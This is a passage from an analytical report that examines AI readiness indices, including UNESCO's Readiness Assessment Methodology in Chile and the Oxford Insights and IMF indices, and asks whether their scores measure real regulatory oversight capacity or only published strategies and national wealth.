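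Local experts can also identify problems that the designers of a global index might not think to include. When asked an open question about obstacles to AI policy, experts in Chile named nine. They said that the four-year presidential term makes long-term policy difficult and that ministries had trouble agreeing on priorities. They also named "substantial knowledge gaps" in the public sector about technology and how to govern it. This last answer is more relevant to oversight than the report's section on public sector capacity, which mostly describes digital government projects and training courses.

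Other reports contain similar detail. The *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), for example, covers the country's work on data protection and cybersecurity laws, as well as its lack of a final AI strategy and some fragmentation in government. An index can easily give half a point for a draft law, but fragmentation is much harder to score, and a score would not help anyone fix it.

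The questions about efficacy, however, establish only whether an evaluation exists, and the RAM does not require the team to carry one out. Chile had evaluated its transparency law twice, once with a survey of officials and people who had requested information. It had not evaluated its rules on AI and had no plans to do so soon. The RAM thus produces its best evidence in countries where somebody has already studied whether the laws work. Poorer countries are likely to have fewer such studies, so their reports may have to rely more on what the laws say.

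### From assessment to policy in Chile

Chile, which the World Bank classifies as a high-income country, was the first to complete the RAM. It started with advantages that many other countries lack. It had adopted a national AI policy in 2021, with an action plan of 70 priority actions and a budget of about US$32 million. The science ministry already wanted to update this policy and used the RAM to help do so.

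UNESCO hired Foresight Consulting, and the process took less than a year, according to Índice Latam's *RAM Methodology*. In June and July 2023, the ministry and UNESCO held discussions on six themes, including work, democracy and regulation. When UNESCO launched the report, it said more than 300 people had taken part in the consultation. Foresight found that participants in the north talked about using AI in mining, while those in the south were more concerned about its effects on the environment. In August 2023, a committee of officials from different ministries met for the first time to contribute to the assessment.

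The resulting report makes twenty recommendations and gives ten of them high priority. One is to create a specialised body to implement AI policy, monitor how people use AI systems under existing law, and propose better regulation. UNESCO also suggests that a future AI law should set up an independent body to monitor and audit compliance. The report assigns this recommendation to the science ministry, with a timeframe of 2023 to 2024. It does not estimate how many technical staff either body would need or what they would cost.

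In May 2024, Chile's government presented its updated AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. The bill combines self-regulation with risk-based rules and sorts AI systems into four classes, from unacceptable risk to no evident risk. According to UNESCO, the science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said the updated policy specifically incorporated the results of the RAM. Índice Latam says the policy incorporated all of the RAM's recommendations.

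It is hard to say how much of this was due to the RAM. The ministry was already planning to update the policy, and a group of parliamentarians had introduced a separate AI bill in April 2023, before the report came out. Also, those crediting the RAM are mainly the minister who took part in it, UNESCO and the consultants who carried it out.

Chile would probably have updated its policy without the RAM, but the RAM seems to have changed some of the policy's content. There is some specific evidence for this on culture. Participants raised the effects of generative AI on the creative industries, the report recommended a working group on them, and the minister later said that the RAM had helped the government develop the policy's treatment of cultural and social impacts. There is no comparable evidence about the technical staff of Chile's regulators. A bill that sorts systems by risk creates work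 for such staff, who must check whether companies have classified their systems correctly.

### Relying on the government

UNESCO can carry out the RAM only where the government agrees. Its coverage of over 70 countries is wide for such a detailed method, but Oxford Insights scores 195. Governments that do not take part may include some with the weakest oversight, so the completed reports are not a representative sample.

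Cooperation gives assessors information that outside researchers would struggle to get. Foresight Consulting says the Chilean ministry provided thorough and reliable information because it wanted to update its policy. But the consultants also found that officials were eager to talk about their use of AI "even if they are not" using it. Busy officials gave little time or insight when the consultants approached them one by one, but were much more forthcoming in a group, when the consultants asked about their work without presenting the questions as an evaluation.

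This is a sensible way to get people talking, but it makes exaggeration more likely. An official who overstates a ministry's use of AI might also overstate a regulator's ability to check it. Assessors could guard against this by asking for examples, such as the last three AI systems the regulator examined and what it did about each.

In some countries, the body that promotes AI also helps to produce the assessment. UNESCO developed India's report with the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, and worked with the National Artificial Intelligence Agency in El Salvador. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* credits strong legal structures with making the country a regional leader on AI readiness indicators. That may be accurate, but readers cannot easily tell how far the agency influenced the findings. A cooperative government does not guarantee a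 flattering result, however. Chile's science ministry was closely involved in the country's assessment, and the report still criticises the data protection law at length.

### Uneven answers and weak comparability

UNESCO accepts that teams may not be able to answer every question. It lets them use local data when international figures are missing, even if the local data are not fully comparable. It also adapts the assessment to the budget, so some assessments are likely to be more thorough than others simply because they had more money. Much of that money comes from donors. The projects that UNESCO lists in its submission cover 15 countries with money from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, 24 with money from Japan and 18 with support from the European Commission, which makes 57 of the roughly 70 countries if none overlap.

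The data can be uneven within a single report too. Chile's report gives total research spending as 0.34% of GDP and spending on natural science and engineering alone as about 0.35%. The part appears larger than the whole because the first figure is from 2020 and the second from 2015. The report also notes a lack of relevant data in the economic dimension. An index would often fill such gaps with estimates, but a written report can leave them visible, which helps readers who want to know what a government has failed to measure.

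A more serious problem is that the reports are hard to compare. UNESCO provides no scale for grading the written answers, and different consultants answer the questions in different years. A development bank could not use the reports to find the ten countries whose regulators most needed engineers. One team might describe a regulator's staff in detail while another left them out, and the bank would not know whether the second country had no such staff or its team had not looked into it.

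The reports also cite rankings from other indices, although UNESCO avoids producing its own. Chile's report lists the country as 36th of 193 for online government services, 74th for cybersecurity and 75th of 195 for open data. These figures give readers some sense of how Chile compares with other countries, but they share the weaknesses of the indices they come from.

UNESCO could make the reports more comparable without ranking countries by publishing the answers to a few closed questions in one table, starting with whether regulators can request information about an AI system. Its current McGovern project includes a synthesis of completed assessments, which would be a good place for the table. To cover technical staff, UNESCO would first have to add a question about them.

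### Ageing reports

AI policy can change considerably between an assessment and its publication. UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) on Bangladesh was in draft in April 2025, but UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) came out only in late November. Chile's 2023 report describes a data protection bill then in its final stages in Congress and an AI policy that the government replaced the following year.

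An old finding can still be useful if nobody has acted on it. *National AI Strategies for AI Governance*, published by CIPIT, a technology law centre in Nairobi, cites Namibia's assessment in urging the government to enact a data protection law. The assessment had recommended clear transparency and accountability measures and privacy safeguards, but Namibia still had no such law when it launched its AI strategy.

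Findings about staff are likely to go out of date faster than findings about laws. A statute usually stays in force until parliament changes it, but a regulator with three engineers can lose all of them to private companies in a few months. UNESCO intends countries to repeat the RAM, but it sets no interval and leaves each government to request the next assessment. A government whose regulator has just lost its engineers has little reason to request one.

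## The case against: scores that reward documents

Oxford Insights and UNESCO both rely heavily on government documents. Critics argue that governments can score well by publishing documents, that the indicators suit rich countries better than poor ones, and that rankings encourage governments to work on their scores instead of their institutions. Most of these critics write about readiness in general, but their arguments also matter for oversight.

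### Five structural problems

Levy Yeyati, an economist at Torcuato di Tella University in Buenos Aires, compared seven leading indices and found that they often assess the same country differently. He attributes these differences to five structural problems.

Index makers define AI readiness differently, so some look for research breakthroughs and others for chatbots in government offices. Indexes also tend to measure what is easy to measure. Countries with good statistics and documents in English look more ready than countries where innovation is informal, such as Kenya with its mobile money services. The data lag behind the technology, so a 2025 ranking may use figures from 2023. Most index makers also apply the same framework to Norway and Nigeria, and give no credit for a rural health tool that works on a poor connection.

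The last problem is political, because every index reflects a view of good AI policy and governments that care about their rank have a reason to adopt that view. Levy Yeyati says they begin to "invest for the index" instead of for their citizens' needs. He gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which set up high-profile AI institutions and recruited foreign talent partly to rise in innovation rankings. Brazil and Chile, by contrast, developed ethical and rights-based frameworks that he considers valuable at home but that earned little international recognition.

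If he is right, oversight is likely to suffer more than most areas of policy. A ministry can publish a strategy within a year with the help of a few consultants. Building a team that can test a bank's credit model takes much longer and would add little or nothing to the country's score.

There is little evidence, however, that governments invest to raise their index scores. Saudi Arabia's target of a top-15 place shows that the government wants a high rank but not that it wasted money to get one. Levy Yeyati also says, on evidence he calls anecdotal, that several Latin American countries published AI strategies, often in English, to become more visible in indices even though they had almost no budget to carry them out. In a later version, *Are We Ready for AI? From Measurement to Policy Governance* (March 2026), he writes only that the problems "might incentivize" such behaviour.

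### Form without function

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why development reforms fail, describe a similar problem in *Building State Capability* (2017). They call it isomorphic mimicry, which means copying the form of a capable institution without its function. The name comes partly from biology, where some harmless snakes avoid predators because they have the same coloured bands as venomous ones.

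Government agencies can gain from looking like successful ones. Donors and investors cannot easily see how well an agency does its job, so they judge it by its laws, structure and published plans. An agency that copies these from a successful country may receive money and approval, which leaves its leaders less reason to attempt difficult changes in how it works. It can look reformed for years without becoming more capable.

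A government that adapts the European Union's AI Act could easily set up an authority that looks complete to an outside researcher but has nobody who can test an AI system.

A single score cannot distinguish mimicry from early development. An authority without technical staff may be a facade, or it may have opened six months ago. The difference appears later, when the government either funds and fills technical posts or leaves them empty.

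### What the 2025 scores show

The pillar scores in the latest Oxford Insights index give some support to the complaint that scores reward documents. Only Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom score 100 for Policy Capacity. The United States scores 92.50. Switzerland and Libya both score 39.00, although Switzerland scores 73.93 for Public Sector Adoption and Libya scores 2.09.

Iida and colleagues do not explain Switzerland's score. A likely reason for the score is that the Swiss government has no conventional national AI strategy and deals with AI mainly through its general digital policy and existing laws. If so, the score reflects how Switzerland organises its policy more than how well the government can carry it out.

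Policy Capacity affects the ranking considerably, even though it appears to have a weight of only 10%. If Switzerland scored 100 in this pillar, it would rank 14th instead of 26th. Egypt would fall from 52nd to 66th if it had Switzerland's actual score.

These contrasts show that a Policy Capacity score is a poor guide to a government's general competence, though they do not prove that policy in Egypt or Serbia exists only on paper. Serbia scores 83.92 for Public Sector Adoption, higher than Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so its digital services seem to work. Oxford Insights also credits Switzerland's institutions elsewhere in the index, with a score of 89.20 for Governance.

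Policy Capacity is defined to include resources, so a better test is whether high scores go to governments that have funded their plans. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) checked 20 African countries for budgets as well as strategies. The table compares its findings for six countries with the Oxford Insights scores.

| Country | Policy Capacity score | Funding for AI policy, according to Shehu and Onunwa |
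|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 100.00 | Possible sources of finance, but no clear budget lines |
| Nigeria | 80.50 | No dedicated funding |
| Kenya | 69.00 | 152 billion shillings (about US$1.1 billion) up to 2030, mainly for infrastructure |
| Mauritius | 65.50 | 25 million rupees for a public sector AI programme in 2025–26 |
| Senegal | 61.00 | A costed plan for carrying out the strategy |
| Ethiopia | 49.50 | 1.13 billion birr (about US$7.7 million) for its AI institute, up 42% in a year |

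The two countries with the highest scores are the two without a clear budget, while Ethiopia has the lowest score despite its dedicated funding, which Oxford Insights' own report mentions. Six countries are too few to establish a pattern, and the pillar also covers policy vision and international cooperation, where Egypt is strong. It chaired the African Union's working group on AI, for example. Egypt has also funded related work, as its first AI strategy came with US$318 million for digital transformation projects, according to *Case Studies of AI Policy Development in Africa* (Diallo, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Even so, a score of 100 does not mean that a policy is fully funded.

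In the Governance pillar, Rwanda and Morocco both score 78.75 and Singapore scores 78.30, a difference that changes a country's total by less than a tenth of a point. Their near-equal scores are surprising because Singapore is much richer than the other two and has a long record of effective administration.

One possible explanation is that the pillar mostly measures whether a government has adopted certain principles and structures. Repeated scores suggest this, as they do for Policy Capacity. Bahrain, Mauritius, Peru, Slovakia, Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates all score exactly 72.50. Rwanda and Morocco may also really have done as much as Singapore, which relies largely on voluntary guidance for AI. We can't rule this out based on Singapore's reputation, because even a good civil service may have examined few AI systems.

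### Strategies as a first step

Defenders of the indices can reply that capacity often begins with a strategy. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that studies AI policy in Africa, argues that a strategy signals commitment, sets spending priorities and gives investors more certainty about future rules. Zambia's strategy, launched in November 2024, extends the communications regulator's mandate to cover AI. A regulator with no responsibility for AI would have little reason to hire anyone who could test it, so the strategy may have been a necessary step.

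Rich countries also tend to write plans before they develop the skills to carry them out. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*, nearly all OECD members have a strategy for AI in government, and 30 of the 36 countries covered have an institution responsible for governing it, but only 13 offer training on using AI in public services. So a gap between plans and skills in a poor country is not, by itself, evidence of mimicry.

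But the gap does not always close with time. The OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* finds that progress in digital government is still concentrated in strategies and frameworks, though many OECD members began this work decades ago. The Global Center on AI Governance has a similar worry about Africa, where many governments are adding AI strategies to digital plans they never completed. It doubts they can enforce AI rules when they have struggled to enforce data protection law.

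Zambia's strategy runs only from 2024 to 2026, with goals for the first 100 days, the first year and the second year. The Center considers this timetable unrealistic, but it makes the strategy easy to check. The strategy will have been a useful first step if the communications regulator has hired technical staff or examined an AI system by the end of the period; otherwise, the extended mandate will have changed little in practice.

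Another reply is that Oxford Insights responded to much of this criticism in its 2025 redesign, which gave strategies less weight and added measures of AI use. Iida and colleagues say they focus strongly on positive outcomes and also consider whether governments uphold people's rights while achieving them.

The new measures are much less useful for measuring oversight. Iida and colleagues use a government's ability to deliver services online as part of their measure of whether it has expanded its use of AI, so an efficient tax website could raise the score of a government that uses little AI. More importantly, every untested system a government adopts gives the regulator more work.

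### A yardstick from elsewhere

The most detailed support for the complaint that indices suit rich countries better comes from Africa. Diallo and colleagues examined the 2022 Oxford Insights index because it covered 52 of the African Union's 55 members, far more than the alternatives. They then compared its scores for Mauritius, Egypt, Kenya and Angola with those countries' laws and policies.

They found that wide coverage concealed large gaps in the underlying data. The indicator for open data came from a survey of 109 countries, only 23 of them in Africa, and African countries outside the survey received a zero instead of being marked as missing data. The indicator for engineering education used a global university ranking in which the only African universities were in South Africa and Egypt. Another ranking, based less on academics' opinions, included universities from five African countries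 in its top 1,000. By 2023, Oxford Insights was estimating most missing values. The 2025 edition includes Somalia and Equatorial Guinea, which the 2022 edition left out.

The country studies are more mixed. In Egypt, Diallo and colleagues argue that the index missed government efforts to attract technology companies, such as lower capital requirements for new firms. In Kenya, they think the score for the Government pillar, 40.36, understated the government's work on AI. They think the index overstated the readiness of Mauritius, the highest-ranked African country that year. It scored 60.34 for Data and Infrastructure, but they find that its data protection law is unclear about the authority's power to prosecute and lacks a process for keeping the rules up to date. They agree with the index about Angola, which ranked 163rd of 181. The country had done little on AI, and 44% of its people lacked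 access to clean water.

Mauritius is the most important of these cases for oversight because the index may have made enforcement look stronger than it was. A bank or aid agency relying on such a score could wrongly conclude that the regulator needed no help. Criticism of global indices usually concerns countries that score too low.

Four countries are too few to show how common such errors are, especially since Diallo and colleagues deliberately chose countries that had made recent efforts on digital policy. Their argument about Kenya also conflicts with the complaint that indices give too much credit for documents. They argue that Kenya deserved a higher score because it had a task force, a ten-year digital plan and a presidential order to draft AI legislation, but a government could produce these without building any capacity. Giving more credit for them would address one criticism of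 the indices but strengthen the other.

Kenya is now about level with Mauritius in the 2025 scores, with 69.00 for Policy Capacity and 70.63 for Governance. The new method may treat Kenya more fairly, but the scores may also reflect the AI strategy that Kenya published in March 2025. Its AI bill was still a draft that October, according to Shehu and Onunwa.

Latin America has tried to solve the problem by building its own index, ILIA, which Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) produces with ECLAC, the United Nations economic commission for the region. ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index ILIA 2025* (2025) covers 19 countries and uses more than 100 sub-indicators. It found that the region accounts for 14% of the world's visits to AI websites, more than its share of internet users, and ranks third in downloads of generative AI apps.

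In the Oxford Insights index, Latin America and the Caribbean scores lowest of nine regions for Development and Diffusion, just below sub-Saharan Africa. A reader of the index would probably not expect heavy chatbot use there, but people in a region with few AI companies and researchers may still use foreign chatbots a great deal. A regulator deciding which AI systems to examine first would learn more from data on what people use than from this score.

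Regional control does not ensure that an index measures practice. Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director, said that the first editions of ILIA concentrated on how prepared countries were, especially on "enabling factors", according to ECLAC's *ILIA 2025*. Only the 2025 edition moved towards measuring how AI is developing in the region and what effects it has. *Rethinking AI Readiness* (2025), a conference paper about Argentina, also criticises standard indices, arguing that static indicators miss how a country's institutions have developed over time. For example, a regulator that has just lost half of its engineers may look the same in a yearly table as one that has just hired its first.

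Levy Yeyati, one of the critics, also offers the best reply to the complaint about foreign standards. He says that Latin America's poor results often reflect a mismatch between the indicators and the region's strengths, but he finds that the region trails in every index he compared, including one based on human rights. After he adjusted for income per person, its countries scored about 9 points below others on the Oxford Insights index and almost 13 points below on the Global Index on Responsible AI. He accepts that biased measures may exaggerate some weaknesses but concludes that the region really is falling behind.

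Some common questions are also worth keeping because donors need to compare countries. Asking whether a regulator has staff who can test an AI system is as reasonable in Zambia as in Norway. The expected number of staff might differ, because Zambia could share a team with its neighbours or specialise in the few systems that matter most there.

### How rankings change governments

Governments do respond to being compared in public. In *Politics by Number* (2015), the political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons examined the United States' annual report on human trafficking. They found that countries were more likely to criminalize trafficking once the report covered them, and also when the US government placed them on a watch list. They argue that published comparisons put social pressure on governments, which care about their reputation at home and abroad.

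This is better evidence of influence than a press release about rising in the rankings, but its relevance to AI is limited. The United States could also cut some kinds of aid to the countries with the worst ratings, a threat that Oxford Insights cannot make. And the main result concerned whether governments passed a law against trafficking, which is a change on paper. Such a law may lead to prosecutions, but those have to be counted separately.

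The World Bank's Doing Business report had a similar influence on economic policy. It ranked countries each year by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found in *The Power of Ranking* (2019) that governments changed their business regulations in response. India's government set a target of reaching the top 50.

The World Bank ended its Doing Business report in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. A law firm hired by the Bank concluded that staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition under pressure from senior officials, which kept the country in 78th place instead of 85th. By then the ranking mattered so much to governments that the Bank had difficulty producing it impartially. For the replacement, Business Ready, the Bank also surveys companies about their experience, so the scores depend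 less on written rules.

No AI ranking has had as much influence as the trafficking report, and nobody has shown that AI rankings have changed policy as clearly as that report changed laws. The most suggestive evidence that they affect policy is the spread of national strategies. Iida and colleagues count 29 countries in sub-Saharan Africa with a strategy in place or in preparation. But Shehu and Onunwa found that only a few African governments had dedicated AI budgets lasting several years. Most relied on donors or on general technology budgets, which officials can easily divert to other uses.

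We would expect this if governments were investing to raise their index scores, but there are other explanations. The African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy in 2024, which gave its members a reason to write their own. Kenya drew on its UNESCO assessment, and Zambia had help from the Tony Blair Institute and the Finnish government, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. Donors may also prefer to fund a strategy rather than a regulator's salaries because a strategy has a clear end date. Separating these causes would require interviews with the officials who commissioned the strategies, or evidence that governments changed their behavior when an index changed its method.

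Rankings may also influence which policies governments consider. Erkkilä (2023), in *Global indicators and AI policy*, studied seven indices, including the Oxford Insights one, and found that newer AI rankings took most of their data from older rankings of competitiveness, innovation and skills. He argues that they therefore present AI mainly as a contest for talent and investment, and draw attention away from alternatives such as regulation. He analysed how the indices are built, so his study does not show that any government neglected its regulator because of them. It also predates the 2025 Oxford Insights edition, which has a separate Governance pillar.

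Influence can be useful if the index measures the right things. CENIA says in *ILIA 2024* (2024) that ILIA played a role in a regional development bank's plans to invest in computing infrastructure, in a working group on AI ethics and in training programmes for businesses. An index maker has an obvious interest in claiming such results, but two of the three involve spending on more than documents. If a well-known index counted regulators' technical staff, some governments might hire more of them to improve their rank. They might also give existing employees new job titles, so the index maker would have to check what work the staff had done.

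Even an honest ranking is a poor target if the ranks are unstable. Cruz reported Vietnam in 57th place in December 2025, and the corrected edition a month later put it in 45th. Taiwan fell from 26th to 31st. A Vietnamese official whose target was the top 50 would have missed it in December and met it in January without doing anything.

Oxford Insights also has a commercial relationship with some of the governments it may rank. Its chief executive writes in the 2025 report that the consultancy has supported many governments in their work on AI. Its advisory council includes an adviser to Bangladesh's AI programme, although the report does not say what part the council plays in scoring. A panel of economists that reviewed Doing Business in 2021 objected to a similar arrangement at the World Bank and recommended that the bank stop accepting payment for coaching countries to improve their scores.

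There is no evidence that Oxford Insights has changed a score to please a client, and its advisory work may help it understand what governments need. It also makes favouritism easier to detect by offering the full dataset for download. However, Iida and colleagues describe the framework and invite governments to submit evidence without explaining how researchers check that evidence or whether the people who advise a government also score it. Oxford Insights could address both concerns by publishing a list of the governments that pay it and marking each score that depends on evidence a government supplied.

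## Whether the scores measure more than wealth and general state capacity

An index can be free of favouritism and still tell a donor little new. Rich countries with effective governments tend to have fast networks, many engineering graduates, good online services and officials with time to write AI strategies, so they do well on almost any readiness index. If a score reflects only wealth and effective government, a donor could learn as much about a country's regulators from a table of national income.

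One way to investigate this is to compare the Oxford Insights index with indices that have other aims. Puerta Pereira describes four of the five in the table below. The fifth is the AGILE Index, which began with 14 countries in 2024 and expanded in *AGILE Index 2025* (2025).

| Index | Maker | Countries | What it aims to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Preparedness Index | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | 174 | How well prepared an economy is to adopt AI |
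| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University | 36 | How active a country is in AI, especially in research and investment |
| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media | 83 | National AI capacity, including talent, research and start-ups |
| AGILE Index | Global AI Governance Observatory | 40 | How developed and effective a country's governance of AI is |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance | 138 | What governments and others do to protect human rights in the use of AI |

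### Two results that seem to conflict

Levy Yeyati compared these five with the Oxford Insights index and the OECD's Going Digital toolkit, which measures digital development in 44 countries and is not specifically about AI. For each pair of indices, he calculated the Pearson correlation across the countries that both cover. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

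The average pairwise correlation among the Oxford Insights, IMF, Stanford, Tortoise and OECD indices was 0.47. Adding AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered it to 0.33. That average still includes the original ten pairs, so the eleven new pairs must average about 0.20. In the 2026 version of his paper, Levy Yeyati takes these figures as evidence of "fundamental disagreements" about what AI readiness is.

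He writes the average correlations as 47% and 33%, which are easy to misread as the share of countries on which the indices agree. If scores follow a bell curve, two indices with a correlation of 0.47 will put two randomly chosen countries in the same order about two-thirds of the time, and two with a correlation of 0.93 will do so almost nine times out of ten.

In July 2026, Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, reported strong agreement instead. They combined the 2023 Oxford Insights index with four other measures:

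- the IMF index
- a score they built from Stanford data on investment, publications, talent and policy
- the United Nations' E-Government Development Index
- World Bank figures for fixed broadband subscriptions

About 149 countries had complete data. The five measures had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.93. Alpha measures how consistently a set of items rises and falls together, and psychologists often use it to check whether a test's questions measure a single trait. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures that accounts for as much of the variation between countries as possible. This combination, the first principal component, accounted for about 76% of the variation. They conclude that all five measures track one underlying factor, which they call national AI capacity.

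### How far the results can be reconciled

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of statistic. If k measures have an average correlation of r, and each has been put on the same scale, then

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

This formula converts each result into the other's terms. The average correlation also gives a minimum for the share of variation that the first principal component accounts for. The conversions below are approximate because Levy Yeyati's pairs cover different sets of countries.

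| | Levy Yeyati, five indices | Levy Yeyati, seven indices | Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues, five measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.47 | 0.33 | about 0.7 |
| Cronbach's alpha | about 0.82 | about 0.78 | 0.93 |
| First principal component | at least 58% | at least 43% | about 76% |

Researchers often treat an alpha above 0.7 as acceptable, so Levy Yeyati's indices would pass the usual test of consistency even though he presents them as disagreeing. Alpha also rises with the number of items, so twenty indices with an average correlation of only 0.33 would have an alpha of 0.91.

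There is still a real difference between average correlations of 0.47 and 0.7, and the countries in each sample probably explain some of it. Levy Yeyati could compare Stanford's index with others only across its 36 countries, and the OECD's only across its 44. Seven of the ten pairs behind his 0.47 average include at least one of these two indices. Almost any two measures will put Denmark ahead of Chad, but the order within a sample of mostly large or rich economies depends on smaller differences, so correlations there tend to be lower. Levy Yeyati acknowledges that coverage and timing may have lowered his figures. He also mentions differences in scale, but converting scores from 0–1 to 0–100 does not change a correlation.

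The indices also measure different things. Levy Yeyati found a correlation of 0.93 between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices, and 0.88 between Tortoise's and Stanford's. But the correlation between the IMF's and Stanford's was only 0.32. Many of Stanford's indicators are national totals, such as AI publications and private investment, which favour large countries. India ranks 4th on Stanford's index and 65th on the IMF's. Estonia, with its small population and strong digital government, ranks 5th on the IMF's and 32nd on Stanford's.

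Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues left out Tortoise, AGILE and the Global Index on Responsible AI, and added measures of e-government and broadband. Most of their measures therefore cover national digital development, and we would expect those to agree. The two studies are compatible if broad readiness indices agree closely with each other but much less with indices of AI research and industry.

Levy Yeyati's averages are still less certain than the agreement between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices. He reports that the Global Index on Responsible AI barely correlates with the others. Yet in his appendix, its governance score has a correlation of 0.79 with the Oxford Insights governance score and 0.78 with the IMF's. It would be odd for the governance scores to agree so closely if the overall scores barely correlate. In a separate chart, he lists 364 countries for the Oxford Insights index,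 which has never covered as many as 200, so some countries probably appear more than once. He doesn't say whether the same problem affects the correlations.

For developing countries, the agreement between the Oxford Insights and IMF indices matters most, because these two cover nearly all of those countries. A donor who sees Kenya do well on both should not treat the scores as independent pieces of evidence.

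### Shared data

Some of this agreement comes from using the same data. The IMF compiles its index from the data of eight institutions, including the United Nations, the World Bank and the World Economic Forum. Hankins and colleagues drew on several of the same sources for the 2023 Oxford Insights index. Eight of their 39 indicators have an identical or very similar counterpart in the IMF index:

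- online government services
- telecommunications infrastructure
- mobile phone subscriptions
- government effectiveness
- accountability
- research spending
- science and engineering graduates
- the share of those graduates who are women

Together, these eight are worth about 18 of the 100 points in the Oxford Insights index. If the rest of the two indices were unrelated, this overlap would produce a correlation well below 0.93. Most of the correlation must therefore come from different indicators that tend to rise together, such as broadband quality and the number of software developers.

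The overlap is greater in the study by Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues. The United Nations builds its e-government index from scores for online services, telecommunications and human capital. The Oxford Insights index includes the online services and telecommunications scores, and the IMF index includes online services, human capital and several telecommunications figures. One of those figures is broadband subscriptions, which Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also count as a separate measure. They acknowledge that the overlap itself produces some of the agreement.

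The choice of measures also makes it doubtful that the common factor is AI capacity. The e-government index and the broadband figures contain nothing about AI, yet they fit the scale well. The e-government index correlates at 0.89 with the Oxford Insights index, slightly more than the IMF index does (0.86). Alpha shows that measures move together, but not what they have in common, and "general digital development" would describe this factor at least as well as "AI capacity".

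National income also enters the scores directly. The 2023 Oxford Insights index includes the cost of an internet-enabled device relative to GDP per person, and the IMF index includes the cost of internet access relative to income. If prices are the same in two countries, the richer one scores better on these measures. Hankins and colleagues filled in missing data with regional and income-group averages, which pulls countries' scores towards what is typical for their income. Their index may therefore correlate with wealth more strongly than countries' real circumstances do.

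### The governance scores

The total scores include a lot of infrastructure and education, so a link with income is not surprising. The governance scores are closer to oversight, but they are also strongly linked to general state capacity. Levy Yeyati found a correlation of 0.85 between the Governance and Ethics dimension of the Oxford Insights index and the IMF's Regulation and Ethics dimension.

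The IMF dimension covers how well the legal system adapts to digital businesses, how effective the government is, and how far citizens can hold it to account. None of these is specific to AI. A correlation of 0.85 means that these general measures account for about 72% of the variation in the Oxford Insights governance scores, so they could predict much of a country's AI governance score without any information about its AI policy.

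By contrast, the same Oxford Insights dimension is only weakly correlated with the AGILE Index's three governance pillars (0.02, 0.15 and 0.16). This could mean that AGILE measures something specific to AI that the other indices do not. But the comparison covers at most 40 countries, and two of the three correlations among AGILE's own governance pillars are negative, so it is unclear what the pillars have in common.

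These results predate the 2025 Governance pillar, whose scores suggest that it measures more than wealth. The table shows the lowest and highest of Iida and colleagues' 2025 scores for 13 countries that Levy Yeyati classes as low-income.

| Pillar | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Infrastructure | 18.43 (Niger) | 33.92 (Rwanda and Uganda) |
| Governance | 3.50 (Liberia) | 78.75 (Rwanda) |

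Infrastructure scores differ by about 15 points among these countries, and Governance scores differ by about 75. Income cannot explain such a large difference in Governance scores, because all of these countries are poor.

General state capacity might explain some of the variation in scores, since Rwanda's government has a reputation for effective administration. It is less convincing as an explanation of why Chad scores 48.67 and Liberia 3.50, since both have weak administrations. The new pillar therefore probably measures something more specific than state capacity, which could be real work on AI governance or just laws and published principles that nobody enforces. More correlations between indices would not settle which it is, because other indices may give credit for the same documents.

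### The missing test

A better test would compare the scores with what regulators do. Researchers would need an outcome for each country, such as the number of AI systems its regulators had examined in the past year. They could then estimate

oversight = a + b × readiness score + c × log(income per person) + d × government effectiveness + error.

Suppose two countries have the same income and equally effective governments, but one scores ten points higher on readiness. If b, the coefficient on the readiness score, is clearly positive, we would expect the higher-scoring country to have more oversight. If b is close to zero, the score adds little to what we could predict from income and government effectiveness alone.

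No published study appears to have run this test, probably because nobody has collected the outcome for enough countries. Levy Yeyati has done part of the work needed by measuring how far income accounts for the scores. In his regressions, income per person and whether a country is in Latin America and the Caribbean together account for 39% of the variation in the Oxford Insights index and 43% in the IMF index. Doubling income per person is associated with about 5 more points on the Oxford Insights index.

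So more than half of the variation comes from something else, which might be AI policy but might also be government effectiveness, population size or errors in the data. Levy Yeyati also argues that high income is not necessarily a precondition for AI readiness, partly because most of the innovation scores he examined correlate fairly weakly with GDP. That is reasonable for innovation, but those scores provide little evidence of whether a poor country's regulator can afford engineers.

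The study by Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues comes closest to the missing test. They found that a country with 10 more points on the Oxford Insights index scores about 0.06 to 0.08 higher on the United Nations' e-government index, which runs from 0 to 1. The association remained after they controlled for income per person, population and region, so readiness scores seem to reflect more than wealth.

However, this result does not show that the scores predict oversight, since good online services are a different outcome. The Oxford Insights index also includes online services, so the score and the outcome partly measure the same thing. The listed controls do not include government effectiveness, which could produce both a high readiness score and good online services.

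Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues also tested whether a higher readiness score in one year led to better digital government in the next. Using about 495 annual observations from 177 countries between 2019 and 2023, they estimated an effect close to zero. They then compared countries up to three years before and after adopting their first national AI strategy, and again found little change.

The study covered a short period. The United Nations publishes its e-government index only every two years, so Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues carried old values forward, and in those years the outcome could not change. Oxford Insights also changed its method during the period, which produced some of the changes in readiness scores. Still, countries score higher on readiness indices for adopting a strategy, and the study found no sign that adopting one soon improved even digital services, which are easier to measure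 than oversight.

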